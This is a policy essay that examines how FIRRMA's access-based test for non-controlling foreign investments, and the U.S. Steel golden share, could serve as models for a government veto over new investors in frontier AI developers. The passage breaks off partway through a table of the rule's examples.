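# FIRRMA's Rule on Non-Controlling Investments as a Model for a Government Veto over Stakes in AI Developers

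## What is a government special share, and what sets off its veto?

A special share, or golden share, gives a government the right to approve or block certain company decisions. It is often a single share, and the power it carries is far out of proportion to its value. Governments have usually created such shares when privatizing companies in strategic industries, to keep a say in the business after selling it. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, cite the British government's share in the defense company BAE Systems and the French government's in Thales as examples, and say such shares are rare in the United States. The Chinese government holds golden shares in technology companies that are otherwise privately funded, according to *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt.

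A government could hold a special share in a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models among the most capable in existence, and might want the share to include a veto over new investors. The veto could apply to investments above a certain percentage, to those that let the investor see or influence something important, or to both. US law already uses the second kind of test for foreign investments. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) extended the reach of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that reviews foreign investments for national security risk, to minority stakes of any size that give the investor a board or observer seat, nonpublic technical information or a part in certain decisions. The rule covers only foreign investors and does not require a special share. Adapting it to a special share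 in an AI developer is a design idea that no statute provides for.

### Owning a slice and holding a veto

Most of the US government's recent shareholdings are ordinary. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the Trump administration has bought stakes in little more than a year, in chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The best known is Intel, in which the government took 433 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, in August 2025. The $8.9 billion deal drew largely on grants Intel was already due to receive, and it made the government Intel's largest shareholder. The government gains or loses with the share price, but a 9.9 percent stake is too small to block a decision that the other owners support.

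The special share that the US government received in U.S. Steel in 2025 pays no dividends and, apart from the right to appoint one director, carries no ordinary votes, as Friedman and colleagues explain. The government cannot sell it. The share is valuable only because the company needs permission to take certain listed actions.

Any veto of this sort has a trigger and a consequence. The trigger is the event that the company must submit for approval. The consequence is what the holder may then do (refuse, or approve with conditions) and what happens to a deal that goes ahead without approval. A trigger that covers every sale of shares would give the government more filings than it can review, and companies will skip approval if the only penalty is a small fine.

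### The U.S. Steel share

The share came out of a foreign takeover. In December 2023 the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel agreed to buy all of United States Steel Corporation for $14.9 billion, and the companies notified CFIUS the following March. CFIUS investigated and referred the deal to President Biden, who prohibited it on January 3, 2025. President Trump ordered a new review in April. His order of June 13, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, repeated Biden's finding that the buyer might act against national security, but allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement with the Treasury Department and other CFIUS agencies.

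The order does not mention a share. That came with the agreement, which, as the law firm Weil points out, is not public. The company's charter is public, however, and Techdirt reprints the relevant article from the version that U.S. Steel filed in mid-2025. Without written consent, the company may not:

- (a) amend the charter, except as the security agreement provides;
- (b) change its name, move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad;
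- (c) cut, waive or delay the capital investments it has promised;
- (d) close, idle or sell the Granite City Works before June 18, 2027, or any other production site before June 18, 2035, leaving aside temporary idling and force majeure;
- (e) depart from the monitoring agencies' recommendations on trade actions;
- (f) make a material acquisition of a US business that competes with it or with its suppliers;
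- (g) let its average spot price over six months drop below 85 percent of a published Midwest steel index;
- (h) take direct financial assistance from the Japanese government, other than commercial loans from Japan's state lenders and support for research in Japan;
- (i) lower employees' base salaries before June 18, 2030;
- (j) materially change how it sources raw materials and steel in the United States, unless the change is meant to benefit the company or its customers.

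Any action on the list is void from the outset if the company takes it without the government's consent, so management cannot close a plant first and dispute the penalty afterwards.

Who gives the consent is the odd part. While Donald Trump is president, the charter requires the consent of Trump, by name, or of his designee. At any other time the power belongs to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House told reporters that the share belongs to "whoever the president is", but as Spotlight PA (2025) noted, the provision does not read that way. In a letter of November 20, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump described himself as the holder of the share and passed the consent powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce. He gave the board seat to another Commerce Department official, David Shapiro. Friedman and colleagues had described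 that seat as one for an independent director, so the independence is presumably from Nippon Steel. (The letter cites a later version of the charter than the one Techdirt reprinted, and the wording of the list may have changed in between.)

The government has used this power. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 Trump blocked U.S. Steel's plans for Granite City, the Illinois plant for which clause (d) sets a separate date.

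The list has a gap that matters for AI companies, since none of the ten rights concerns who may invest in U.S. Steel or who may see its technology. Clause (h) comes closest, but it covers financial aid from a foreign government, not ownership. Clause (f) covers businesses that U.S. Steel buys, not investments in U.S. Steel itself. Clause (a) might incidentally apply to an investor, because a company normally has to amend its charter to create a new class of shares. Technology appears only in an exception to clause (j), for imports that speed up the transfer of technology into American plants.

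Nippon Steel bought all of U.S. Steel, so there were no outside shareholders to screen, and two administrations had already examined Nippon Steel itself. The unpublished agreement may cover technology in more detail. The public terms give someone drafting a similar share for an AI developer a structure to copy: a closed list of acts, a named person who must consent to them, and a rule that any listed act taken without consent is void. But they offer almost no acts to put on that list.

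### What an investor might want, and how a trigger could catch it

Most investors in a frontier developer want a financial return. Some also want influence, such as a board seat or a say in what the company trains, how it protects its systems and whom it sells to. An investor that has its own AI projects or is backed by a government might want the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model without the company's help. Or it might want the training methods, the know-how about data, code and failed experiments that would let it build a comparable model.

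Of these, only profit is proportional to the size of the stake. Influence depends on it loosely, since a company short of cash can offer a board seat to a 2 percent holder, and a company with many willing investors can refuse one to a 12 percent holder. Access to weights and methods hardly depends on it at all, because owning shares does not entitle anyone to a copy of a model. A single disclosure through a side contract, a research partnership or a careless set of board papers is enough to give an investor that access.

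An equity threshold is a trigger set at a percentage of shares or votes. If a developer's charter requires government consent before any holder passes 10 percent, a pension fund that wants to go from 9 percent to 11 must get that consent, even if it has no director on the board and sees only the published accounts.

An access-based trigger depends on the rights or information the investor receives, regardless of the size of the stake. Suppose a chip company buys 1 percent of the same developer under a contract that gives its engineers a monthly briefing on training methods. The briefing means that the purchase needs consent, unless the parties remove it from the contract.

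A 10 percent threshold would have missed the chip company. But it would have been far easier to apply, because counting shares takes an afternoon, while finding out what an investor will learn means reading every side agreement and trusting that none is missing.

### The stakes proposed in 2026

Several people have proposed government stakes in AI companies, and the proposals deal mainly with who gets the money. Semafor reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had first pitched the idea to the administration in 2025, and according to Fortune (2026) its chief executive, Sam Altman, formally proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. In July, it emerged that OpenAI might give the government a 5 percent stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* attributes the figure to the Financial Times and cites a person familiar with the matter who called the conversations "very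 preliminary". OpenAI hoped that other laboratories would hand over similar stakes. The government acquired its Intel shares under an existing law, the CHIPS Act, but a deal with the AI companies would probably need a new act of Congress.

Administration officials disagreed about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored using them to seed Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for Americans, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred something like a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Semafor reported in June that the administration had not decided and that there was little interest in the industry outside OpenAI, with executives at Microsoft and Meta unenthusiastic about the idea.

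The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont on June 18, 2026, would levy a one-time tax, payable in newly issued shares, that would give the government 50 percent of each company taxed. A developer with 100 million shares outstanding would issue another 100 million to the government. Whenever the company issued more shares, including shares for employees, it would issue matching shares to the government, so new investors could never dilute the government's stake below half. The tax would fall on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, computing hardware, advanced robotics or AI services. The last category covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations.

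The bill would put the shares into a fund under a seven-member commission. The commission would cast all the shares' votes and fill as many board seats as the shares could win. The directors it chose could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of the company's profits without being liable. In June, Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

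Anthropic's position is less clear. In a policy framework published that June, it spoke favorably of sovereign wealth funds and of capital accounts for citizens, and the Sanders bill quotes it as a supporter of the general idea. But supporting a public fund is not the same as offering shares. In July, Reuters' *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake* cited a source for the claim in its headline, and The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* reported denials from both sides. In November, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) still described the Sanders bill and the OpenAI offer as proposals.

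As reported, none of these plans would give the government a veto over other investors. The Sanders bill comes closest, though indirectly. With half the votes, the commission could defeat any resolution that needs a majority shareholder vote, so it could block some mergers and share issues. It could not stop one investor from selling existing shares to another, since that normally needs no shareholder vote.

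The other route is a section on "structural separation". Within 90 days, an AI company could no longer have an owner engaged in any non-AI business, or share an officer or director with a company outside AI. Read literally, this would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI because Microsoft also sells office software, and it might even apply to ordinary investment funds. But the section bans owners by line of business and doesn't provide for review of individual investments, so an investor whose only business was AI could still buy a stake and receive any information the company chose to share.

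### The case against government shareholding

Critics make several objections, and they do not all apply to a special share.

The most common worry is about incentives. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a government with a large stake has a reason to make sure the companies never fail. Sanders's drafters anticipated this and added a "no bailout" clause, which forbids the commission to spend the fund's money on rescuing an AI company. This only partly addresses the worry, because Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money. Axios raises a related worry about the 5 percent stake in OpenAI. The White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models, and a shareholder has a financial interest in that decision.

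Reason (2026) calls the Sanders tax a seizure of property that also adds a new regulatory regime. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator replies that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, so the public is claiming a share of something it helped to make. He adds that the public must be able to slow the technology down. These two aims conflict. His office estimates the fund at $7 trillion and proposes to pay out 5 percent a year, or a little over $1,000 a person. Voters who receive that check may not welcome a commission that slows down the companies that fund it.

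Others doubt the money would arrive. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that he expects no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time. Defenders can point to Intel, whose shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026, but this is weak evidence about AI laboratories because Intel is only one company and chip stocks rallied broadly.

A special share like the one in U.S. Steel avoids most of these problems. It pays nothing, so the government has no investment to protect and no profit to weigh against a safety decision. The other owners keep their economic interest, though a veto over buyers may well lower the price they can get for their shares.

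A special share is still open to the complaint about discretion. Klaassen describes the government's new holdings as "bids for control", and a special share gives the government nothing but control. Techdirt objects that the U.S. Steel charter hands a private company's decisions to one politician, whereas a normal security review would run through agencies with expertise and continuity. A better-designed holder would help. Members of the Sanders commission, for instance, would serve fixed five-year terms and be protected from dismissal without cause, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. But any holder also needs limits on what it may refuse. The article in U.S. Steel's charter sets out no grounds on which consent must be given or withheld, so the president may refuse any listed matter for any reason.

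## Why did Congress extend foreign investment review to stakes without control?

Before 2018, CFIUS could review a foreign investment only if it might give a foreigner control of a US business. President Ford set up the committee in 1975, when Americans feared that newly rich oil exporters would buy key assets, but it could only monitor and report. In 1988, after a run of Japanese acquisitions, Congress let the president block a foreign takeover on national security grounds without declaring an emergency, as Heath Tarbert, an assistant Treasury secretary, told senators in *Testimony of the Honorable Heath P. Tarbert*. Lawmakers wrote at the time that they did not mean to authorize investigations of investments that could not lead to foreign control. Congress kept that limit when it rewrote the law in 2007.

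### Control without a percentage

Congress left regulators to define control. The Treasury Department's *Regulations Pertaining to Mergers, Acquisitions, and Takeovers by Foreign Persons* (2008) defined it as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" at a company, by any means and whether or not the holder uses that power. The means listed include a majority of the votes, a dominant minority, board seats, contracts and a special share. The current definition, in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, still includes special shares. A foreign government with a share like the one in U.S. Steel could well count as controlling the company, even if it owned no other part of the business.

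Under the 2008 rules, a foreign investor with 10 percent or less of the votes did not have control if it held the stake solely as a passive investment. But the Treasury Department stressed that the rules had never exempted a stake because of its size alone. If a foreign investor bought 9 percent and negotiated the right to decide important matters, CFIUS could review the purchase.

Under the 2008 rules, a small stake escaped review if it gave the investor no control, however much the investor could learn. Suppose a foreign fund buys 6 percent of a chip start-up and sends an observer to its board meetings. The observer has no vote but reads the technical papers and hears which designs failed. The fund may learn how to make the chip, yet its stake would have escaped review because influence short of control was not enough. Congress couldn't fix this by lowering an ownership threshold, because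 the rules didn't set one for control.

CFIUS also depended on companies to file voluntarily. It could open a review on its own, but from 2005 through 2007 it reviewed fewer than one in ten foreign acquisitions.

### The Pentagon's study of venture capital

The most detailed case for change came from the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a Defense Department office that works with technology companies. In *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, Brown and Singh (2018) counted 1,201 US venture deals (funding rounds for young private companies) that included Chinese investors between January 2010 and October 2017. These rounds were worth about $31 billion, or 8 percent of all the money raised. They peaked in 2015 at 271 rounds worth $11.5 billion, or 16 percent of that year's total. Over the whole period, AI companies accounted for 81 rounds and $1.3 billion. A third of the deals came at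 the seed or angel stage, before a company has proved its idea, which Brown and Singh took as a sign that the investors wanted an early look at promising technology.

The headline figures overstate Chinese investment because they include the full value of every round that a Chinese investor joined, including the American money. For 2015, Brown and Singh estimate the Chinese contribution at $3 billion to $4 billion, roughly 5 percent of the $72 billion raised that year. Their executive summary also presents the 16 percent as a share of deals, although the body of the study gives it as a share of deal value. The 537 investors behind the totals ranged from individuals and hedge funds to large internet companies and state funds, and some presumably wanted only a return.

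The study offers even less on how a minority investor obtains technology. Brown and Singh write that many of China's government-funded venture firms invest to gain experience with advanced technologies and access to talent, not simply to make money. Their fullest example is Quixey, a Silicon Valley start-up that had the Chinese company Alibaba as both a large investor and an important customer. Citing a Washington Post report, they write that Alibaba refused to pay Quixey for search technology it had built for Alibaba, then used the start-up's shortage of cash to win favorable financing terms. This left Alibaba better placed to bid for the technology or the company. If this account is right, Alibaba gained its advantage by withholding payment, not through a board seat or technical briefing.

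Brown and Singh concede that they have too few examples to show a standard method. They also describe investment as one of many routes, alongside espionage, hacking and academic research, and they don't estimate how much technology left the country through minority stakes. But they do establish that no agency tracked venture investment and that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over most of it.

In an appendix, Brown and Singh list the gaps in what the committee could review, including minority stakes short of control, technology licenses, purchases from bankrupt companies, and joint ventures to which an American company contributes technology. They also count the lack of a fixed definition of control as a strength of the old system, because a test such as 51 percent of the shares would have let more deals escape review.

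Tarbert supported the case from inside the committee. He testified that CFIUS had identified investments that posed a security risk but fell short of control, and that some parties might be structuring their deals to stay just below the threshold for control. He named none of these deals, so the public could not check his claim. If he was right, his testimony is better evidence for an access test than the venture figures are, because an investor that gives up its voting rights to avoid a review but keeps its technical briefings shows that it values the briefings more.

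CFIUS was already struggling to keep up with its caseload, and any new jurisdiction would add to it. By his figures, the committee had handled fewer than 100 cases a year in 2009 and 2010 and nearly 240 in 2017. About 70 percent of the 2017 cases went on to a full investigation, compared with 4 percent in 2007.

### The bill and its missing clause

On November 8, 2017, Senators John Cornyn, Dianne Feinstein and eight colleagues introduced the *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2017*, printed in the Congressional Record (2017). It would have let CFIUS review any foreign investment in a critical technology or critical infrastructure company unless the investment was passive. An investment was not passive if the investor received nonpublic technical information, got a board or observer seat, took part in substantive decisions beyond voting its shares, or had a "parallel strategic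 partnership" with the company. These rules applied "without regard to how low" the stake was.

The bill also allowed regulators to set a level of ownership above which no investment would count as passive. CFIUS could then have reviewed investments of any size that gave the investor access, and large enough stakes even without access. The definition that Treasury later adopted for non-controlling investments has no such ownership threshold and no partnership test. It relies on a narrower list of access and rights.

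Another clause went well beyond investment. CFIUS would have reviewed any deal, including joint ventures, in which a US critical technology company gave a foreign party both intellectual property and related support, with an exemption only for ordinary customer relationships. For example, an American chip designer might license a design to a new venture in Shanghai and send engineers to teach the staff how to make it. The know-how would leave the country even though nobody had bought a share of the American company.

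Christopher Padilla, an IBM executive who had represented the Commerce Department on CFIUS matters, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on January 18, 2018. His testimony, *CFIUS Reform* (Padilla, 2018), supported review of "a limited number" of non-controlling investments, so IBM and the bill's sponsors largely agreed on the minority-stake rule. But Padilla objected that the bill would also turn CFIUS into a second export control agency. He said the committee would go from about 250 cases a year to thousands or even tens of thousands, including the sale of a server with technical support to a bank in Singapore. He also warned that because the controls would bind only American companies, foreign competitors would take business from them.

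Some of his examples were strained, such as his warning that the bill could cover trademark licenses. The clause required both intellectual property and associated support, and it applied only to critical technology companies. His stronger objection was that the bill left regulators to define its key terms, so no company could tell what counted as an ordinary customer relationship. A law-firm commentary in The National Law Review added that the clause would also cover transfers within the United States if the recipient was under foreign control.

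IBM had a commercial interest in the outcome. According to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Works on Foreign Deal Curbs*, the company hoped that building its technology into China's business infrastructure would later win it Chinese customers, and General Electric and Microsoft also saw China as a crucial market.

According to the law firm Covington (2018), Cornyn replied at the hearing that CFIUS review would complement export controls without duplicating them. In a later floor speech, quoted by BloombergQuint, he called the joint ventures "essentially acquisitions by another name". Tarbert pointed out that the bill let CFIUS exempt transfers that export controls already handled.

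Both sides agreed that the export control lists were out of date. If a technology is on a list, a company may need a license to send it abroad. Brown and Singh had argued that the lists described finished products and lagged behind new technology, that start-ups might not understand the rules, and that getting allies to adopt the same control could take three years. Padilla accepted part of this, noting that the Defense Department had stopped updating its own list of militarily critical technologies and that the lists badly needed updating. But he wanted the government to repair them, using a 2012 regulation that already let it control a new technology at once while it sought agreement from allies. Cornyn wanted a committee that could examine a transfer even if the technology had not been listed.

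Padilla's side won. The Senate bill reached the calendar on May 22, 2018, and went no further on its own, according to LegiScan's *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018*. FIRRMA instead became law on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense authorization act. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2019) lists the four kinds of transaction that it added to CFIUS's jurisdiction:

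- purchases and leases of certain real estate;
- non-controlling investments that bring specified access, rights or involvement;
- changes in an investor's rights that would produce control or that kind of access;
- arrangements designed to evade review.

Congress dropped the clause on intellectual property and instead included the Export Control Reform Act in the same defense act. That law requires the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and control their export. Any technology Commerce controls this way automatically becomes a critical technology for CFIUS.

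This bargain explains why the rule requires an equity investment. If a foreign chip company buys 1 percent of an AI developer that works on a listed technology, and receives monthly briefings on training methods, CFIUS can review the purchase. If the company pays cash for the same briefings and buys no shares, CFIUS generally can't review the deal unless the parties chose that structure to evade review. Only an export control that covered the information in the briefings could then stop them. The risk is the same in both cases. Congress limited the rule to equity investments because it had settled a dispute over which agency should police technology transfers, and nobody had shown that contracts were safer than shares. A special share modeled on the rule will have the same gap unless the drafter closes it.

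Investment funds, many of which have foreign investors, feared that the new rule would cover nearly every deal they made. In response, Congress added an exception for foreigners who invest through American-managed funds and get neither control nor technical information, according to a law firm's guide on Mondaq.

### From pilot program to full rules

Congress gave Treasury up to 18 months to put the new jurisdiction into effect but allowed it to test parts earlier. Treasury began a pilot program on November 10, 2018, less than three months after FIRRMA became law. The program covered US businesses that produced, designed, tested or developed critical technologies for use in listed industries. It did not cover companies that only used such technologies, or infrastructure and personal data businesses whose work involved no critical technology.

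Within that group, the pilot applied to foreign takeovers and to non-controlling investments that gave the investor a board or observer seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a role in decisions about the technology. Filing had been purely voluntary, but the pilot required the parties to a covered deal to send CFIUS at least a declaration, a filing of about five pages, roughly 45 days before closing. According to Mondaq's guide, the penalty for failing to file could be as high as the value of the deal.

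The full rules took effect on February 13, 2020, the last date the statute allowed, and extended the access test to infrastructure and personal data. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) describes how officials responded to public comments on the pilot and the 2019 proposal. They kept mandatory filing for critical technologies, which they had considered dropping. But they planned to replace the pilot's list of industries with a test based on whether the technology needs an export license, which would tie CFIUS still more closely to the export control lists. They also revised the definitions of sensitive personal data and of the foreign investors exempt from the new rule, and added an example covering foreign investment in a parent company whose subsidiary makes critical technology.

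Treasury turned down other requests. Some commenters thought that the bar for control was too low and discouraged investment. Treasury answered that Congress had not told it to narrow the definition, so the old control test remained alongside the new access test. Others worried that investors buying instruments that convert into shares later might have to file before it was clear that CFIUS had jurisdiction. Treasury kept the text but explained that buying such an instrument is not reviewable by itself if it brings neither control nor the listed access. When filing is mandatory, the deadline is 30 days before the investor acquires the control or access, which may be long after it has paid.

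## What makes a minority stake a covered investment?

Section 800.211 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a "covered investment", a stake that CFIUS can review even though it brings no control. An investment qualifies only if all of these are true:

- The investor is a foreign person.
- The investor acquires equity in the company, directly or through another entity.
- The company is a TID US business, one that deals in critical technologies, listed critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. (TID stands for technology, infrastructure and data.)
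- The deal could not give the investor control.
- The investment gives the investor access to material nonpublic technical information, a position connected with the board, or involvement in certain decisions beyond voting its shares. Any one of the three is enough.

Some investors from allied countries are exempt, and the definition leaves out certified airlines.

The rule's wording has been stable. The text in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, current to January 2025, matches the 2020 rule, and the eCFR's definition of control was unchanged in August 2026. The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) invited comments in February on simpler reviews and a program for known investors, but it amended no definition. Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026) reports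 that officials expect to open a fast track for frequent filers in 2027.

### A foreign investor and a piece of equity

Whether an individual investor is foreign depends on nationality, not residence. A company is foreign if it is organized under foreign law and either runs its business from abroad or has its main stock listing there, unless Americans ultimately own most of it. Even then, it is foreign if a foreign investor controls it. In a pair of examples in the Treasury Department's rule, Americans own 55 percent of an overseas company and many unrelated foreigners own the rest. The company is foreign only in the example where one of the foreign shareholders controls it. For the same reason, a fund incorporated in the United States is a foreign person if a foreign government controls it.

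The investor must acquire equity or something that can turn into equity, such as a convertible note. With convertible instruments, CFIUS considers how soon conversion is likely, whether the investor can bring it about, and whether the resulting stake and rights can already be determined. If a foreign company buys notes that convert only after an event outside its control, into a number of shares that cannot yet be calculated, CFIUS ignores the notes until conversion is near. If the buyer may convert them at will after six months, into a 50% stake in the issuer, CFIUS may consider those rights from the start.

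A loan, even a secured one, is not a covered investment by itself. But a foreign bank makes a covered investment if it lends to a TID US business and receives dividends and a seat on its fifteen-member board, because those are the rights of an owner.

A deal that transfers technology without equity cannot be a covered investment. In one of the rule's examples, a foreign company licenses a US manufacturer's technology for making armored personnel carriers. In another, a foreign company buys a US firm's proprietary software but none of its staff, customer lists or other assets. Neither company gains control of a US business either. By the same reasoning, CFIUS could not normally review a cash sale of a developer's model weights to a foreign company. When commenters asked for examples of technology transfers, the Treasury Department referred them to the export regulations.

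### A company with something to protect

A US business is any entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, whoever owns it. It becomes a TID US business if it produces, designs, tests, manufactures, fabricates or develops a critical technology. Most critical technologies are on export control lists. The category includes weapons on the munitions list, many items with both civilian and military uses, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the emerging and foundational technologies that the Commerce Department controls. (Whether a frontier developer's models are on any of these lists is a separate question.) Other companies are TID US businesses because they own, run or service listed infrastructure, such as a large pipeline, or because they hold certain kinds of personal data, often on more than a million people.

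A company that handles a critical technology does not always qualify. In the Treasury Department's examples, a manufacturer that buys a listed component and only checks that the part fits its own product is not "testing" a critical technology. But a company that last made a listed product six months ago still qualifies if it has kept the equipment and know-how. An AI developer that had stopped training a listed type of model would presumably still qualify for as long as it could train another.

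### Ruling out control

A stake that could give the investor control is not a covered investment, but CFIUS can still review it under its older power over foreign control. That power applies to every US business, with or without sensitive technology, and to investors from every foreign country.

Control means the power to decide important matters, and the definition in the eCFR lists ten kinds. Those most relevant to an AI developer are:

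- selling or pledging the company's principal assets;
- closing, moving or substantially altering research facilities;
- major spending, and issues of shares or debt;
- choosing new lines of business;
- signing or ending significant contracts;
- policies on nonpublic technical information;
- appointing or dismissing senior managers, or employees with access to sensitive technology.

The list is open-ended, since power over "similarly important matters" also counts.

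An investor can control a company under the rule while owning little of its stock. In one example, a foreign private equity fund buys 7 percent of a US company's voting shares and gets the right to terminate the company's significant contracts. In another, a foreign company buys 9 percent and gets several vetoes, including one over the dismissal of senior executives. Neither investor could win a shareholder vote alone, but both have control because their contracts give them power over important matters. The rule counts the power to block a decision as well as the power to make one.

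A larger stake can carry less power than a smaller one. A foreign company that buys 13 percent and may appoint one of seven directors does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders. The definition lists six of these, including the rights to block the sale of substantially all the company's assets, to block contracts between the company and its majority investors, and to buy enough new shares to keep the investor's percentage from falling. These rights protect the investor's money without letting the investor run the business. CFIUS decides case by case whether other protections also leave the investor without control.

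CFIUS also considers whether investors act together. Suppose five unrelated foreign investors each own 10 percent of a US company and an American owns the other half. The five have control if they have even an informal arrangement to act in concert, but not if they vote independently.

The line between a controlling and a non-controlling stake is not always clear. Under the control examples, the 7 percent investor that can end major contracts has control. In another of the rule's examples, a foreign company buys 4 percent of a business that runs a container terminal at a strategic seaport and can approve or reject the terminal's customers. The Treasury Department describes this stake as non-controlling, though choosing a port's customers sounds no less important than ending major contracts. The distinction usually doesn't affect whether CFIUS can review a deal, because it can review both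 kinds. It does matter for an exempt investor from an allied country, which is excused from the access test but still subject to the control test.

The definition also names "a special share" as a means of control. The special share in U.S. Steel covers several matters on CFIUS's list, such as closing plants and amending the charter, but a much narrower share could also give a foreign government control. The list includes "issuances of equity," so a veto over the sale of new shares could be enough by itself.

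The US government would not need CFIUS's approval for its own special share, because the rule's definition of a foreign government excludes it. But under the standard CFIUS applies to foreigners, a government that can veto new investors may control the company, even if its share carries no other right.

### Access to technical information

For critical technologies, "material nonpublic technical information" is information that is unavailable to the public and "necessary" to design, develop, test or make the technology, including processes, techniques and methods. The standard for infrastructure is looser and covers any nonpublic knowledge or understanding of a listed facility's design, location or operation, including its security weaknesses. Neither standard covers financial information about the company's performance.

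FindLaw reproduces two examples that show when an investor has access to technical information. In the first, a foreign company buys 4 percent of a business that services the control system of a large interstate oil pipeline. The deal entitles the buyer to the system's source code, which is not public, so the buyer has access to technical information. In the second, a foreign fund buys 5 percent of a company that is developing a critical technology. The company promises to notify the fund, without technical details, when it has completed a demonstration prototype, so the fund does not get access to technical information. The Treasury Department added the second example after commenters asked whether the definition covered the routine updates that minority investors receive.

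If a developer's models counted as a critical technology, an email announcing that a training run had finished would resemble the notice about the prototype, and one with the training code attached would resemble the pipeline's source code. Much of what a competitor would like to know falls between these two cases. A list of failed experiments could save a competitor months of work, but a capable team could build the model without it, so the list may not be "necessary". The cost of a single training run is a financial figure, but an engineer could use it to estimate the size of the run.

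Treasury did little to settle such cases. It told commenters that the answer depends on the facts, that information needed to reverse engineer a component may qualify, and that anything readily available to people with no connection to the company is probably public.

The definition is broad in that CFIUS can review access to any such information "in the possession of" the company, whether or not the company created it. If an AI developer holds a supplier's confidential chip designs and an investor may inspect them, that access counts even if the investor learns nothing about the developer's models.

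Access to information can make a stake a covered investment even if the investor never looks at the information. When some commenters asked whether theoretical or potential access should count, the Treasury Department answered that jurisdiction exists once the company has afforded the investor access, "regardless of whether or when the investor exercises the right". CFIUS can therefore rely on the investment agreement and need not prove what anybody read. This approach works less well when nothing is written down. In the rule's examples, access is always part of the deal, and none concerns an investor whose engineers learn things by socializing with the company's engineers.

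### A position connected with the board

CFIUS can also review a non-controlling stake that gives a foreign investor a board seat, the right to observe board meetings or the right to nominate a director. This applies even if the investor learns nothing technical. In the Treasury Department's example, a foreign company buys 4 percent of a business that manufactures a critical technology. The purchase is a covered investment because the foreign company may also send an observer to board meetings.

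A right to nominate someone to the board counts even if the other shareholders can reject the nominee. The definition does not require the nominee to be foreign, so a foreign investor cannot avoid review by promising to choose an American. A seat at a parent company also counts when a subsidiary makes the technology, and the definition covers any "equivalent governing body", whatever it is called.

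A board position is the simplest of the three kinds of access and rights to check, because a lawyer can find it in the shareholder agreement without knowing anything about the technology. But covering board positions also gives CFIUS jurisdiction over some harmless seats, including those of investors who only want to monitor their investment.

### A say in decisions

The broadest category is involvement in the company's decisions. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.229 Involvement* defines this as a right or ability to participate, "whether or not exercised". Giving advice or providing input into a final decision is enough. The definition also covers sitting on a committee that makes decisions, holding a veto, and advising on the appointment of officers.

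The rule makes an exception for voting shares, so a foreign investor with 12 percent of a company may vote against a merger at the shareholders' meeting without being "involved" in the decision. An investor with 4 percent is involved if the company must consult it before licensing a critical technology to others, which is one of the rule's examples. The company can ignore the advice, but the investor still hears about the license in advance and has a chance to influence it. Ordinary votes are presumably exempt because every shareholder has them. Without the exception, any purchase of voting shares could be reviewable.

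The decision must also be part of "substantive decisionmaking", the process by which a company settles significant matters. The Treasury Department's list includes:

- prices, sales and particular contracts;
- supply arrangements;
- corporate strategy;
- research and development, including its location and how the company divides the budget;
- access to critical technologies and to nonpublic technical information;
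- physical and cyber security protocols;
- strategic partnerships.

Much of what the leaders of an AI developer discuss would fit on this list. For example, an investor might have a right to be consulted on how the company divides its computing power between research projects or which cloud provider may store the model weights. Purely administrative decisions do not count.

The seaport case falls into this category because the 4 percent investor's power to approve customers gives it a role in managing the terminal. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.245 Substantive decisionmaking* also gives a version in which the investor can no longer reject customers but can claim certain tax credits for the terminal on its own return, which prevents the company from claiming them. This right may cost the company a lot of money, but it does not involve the investor in running the port, so the stake is not a covered investment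 on that ground.

Finally, the decision must relate to the sensitive part of the business. For critical technologies, this means their "use, development, acquisition, or release". The equivalent clause for personal data adds "safekeeping". The difference could matter if an investor's only right is to be consulted on how a developer guards its model weights. The list of substantive decisions includes security protocols and mentions the storage and protection of critical technologies, but the operative clause for those technologies omits safekeeping. CFIUS could argue that these decisions are covered anyway, because weak security leads to release or because storage is part of use. A charter could avoid this argument by adding "safekeeping" to the clause.

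The definition of involvement also lacks the list, found in the definition of control, of minority protections that do not by themselves give an investor control. One such protection is the right to block contracts between the company and its majority investors. But if one of those contracts would license a critical technology to a majority investor, the right looks like a veto over the technology's release, and it could therefore make the stake a covered investment.

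### What the percentages show

The rule applies "irrespective of the percentage of voting interest acquired", and its examples, arranged by size, show what this means:

| Stake | What comes with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Source code for a pipeline's control system | Covered investment |
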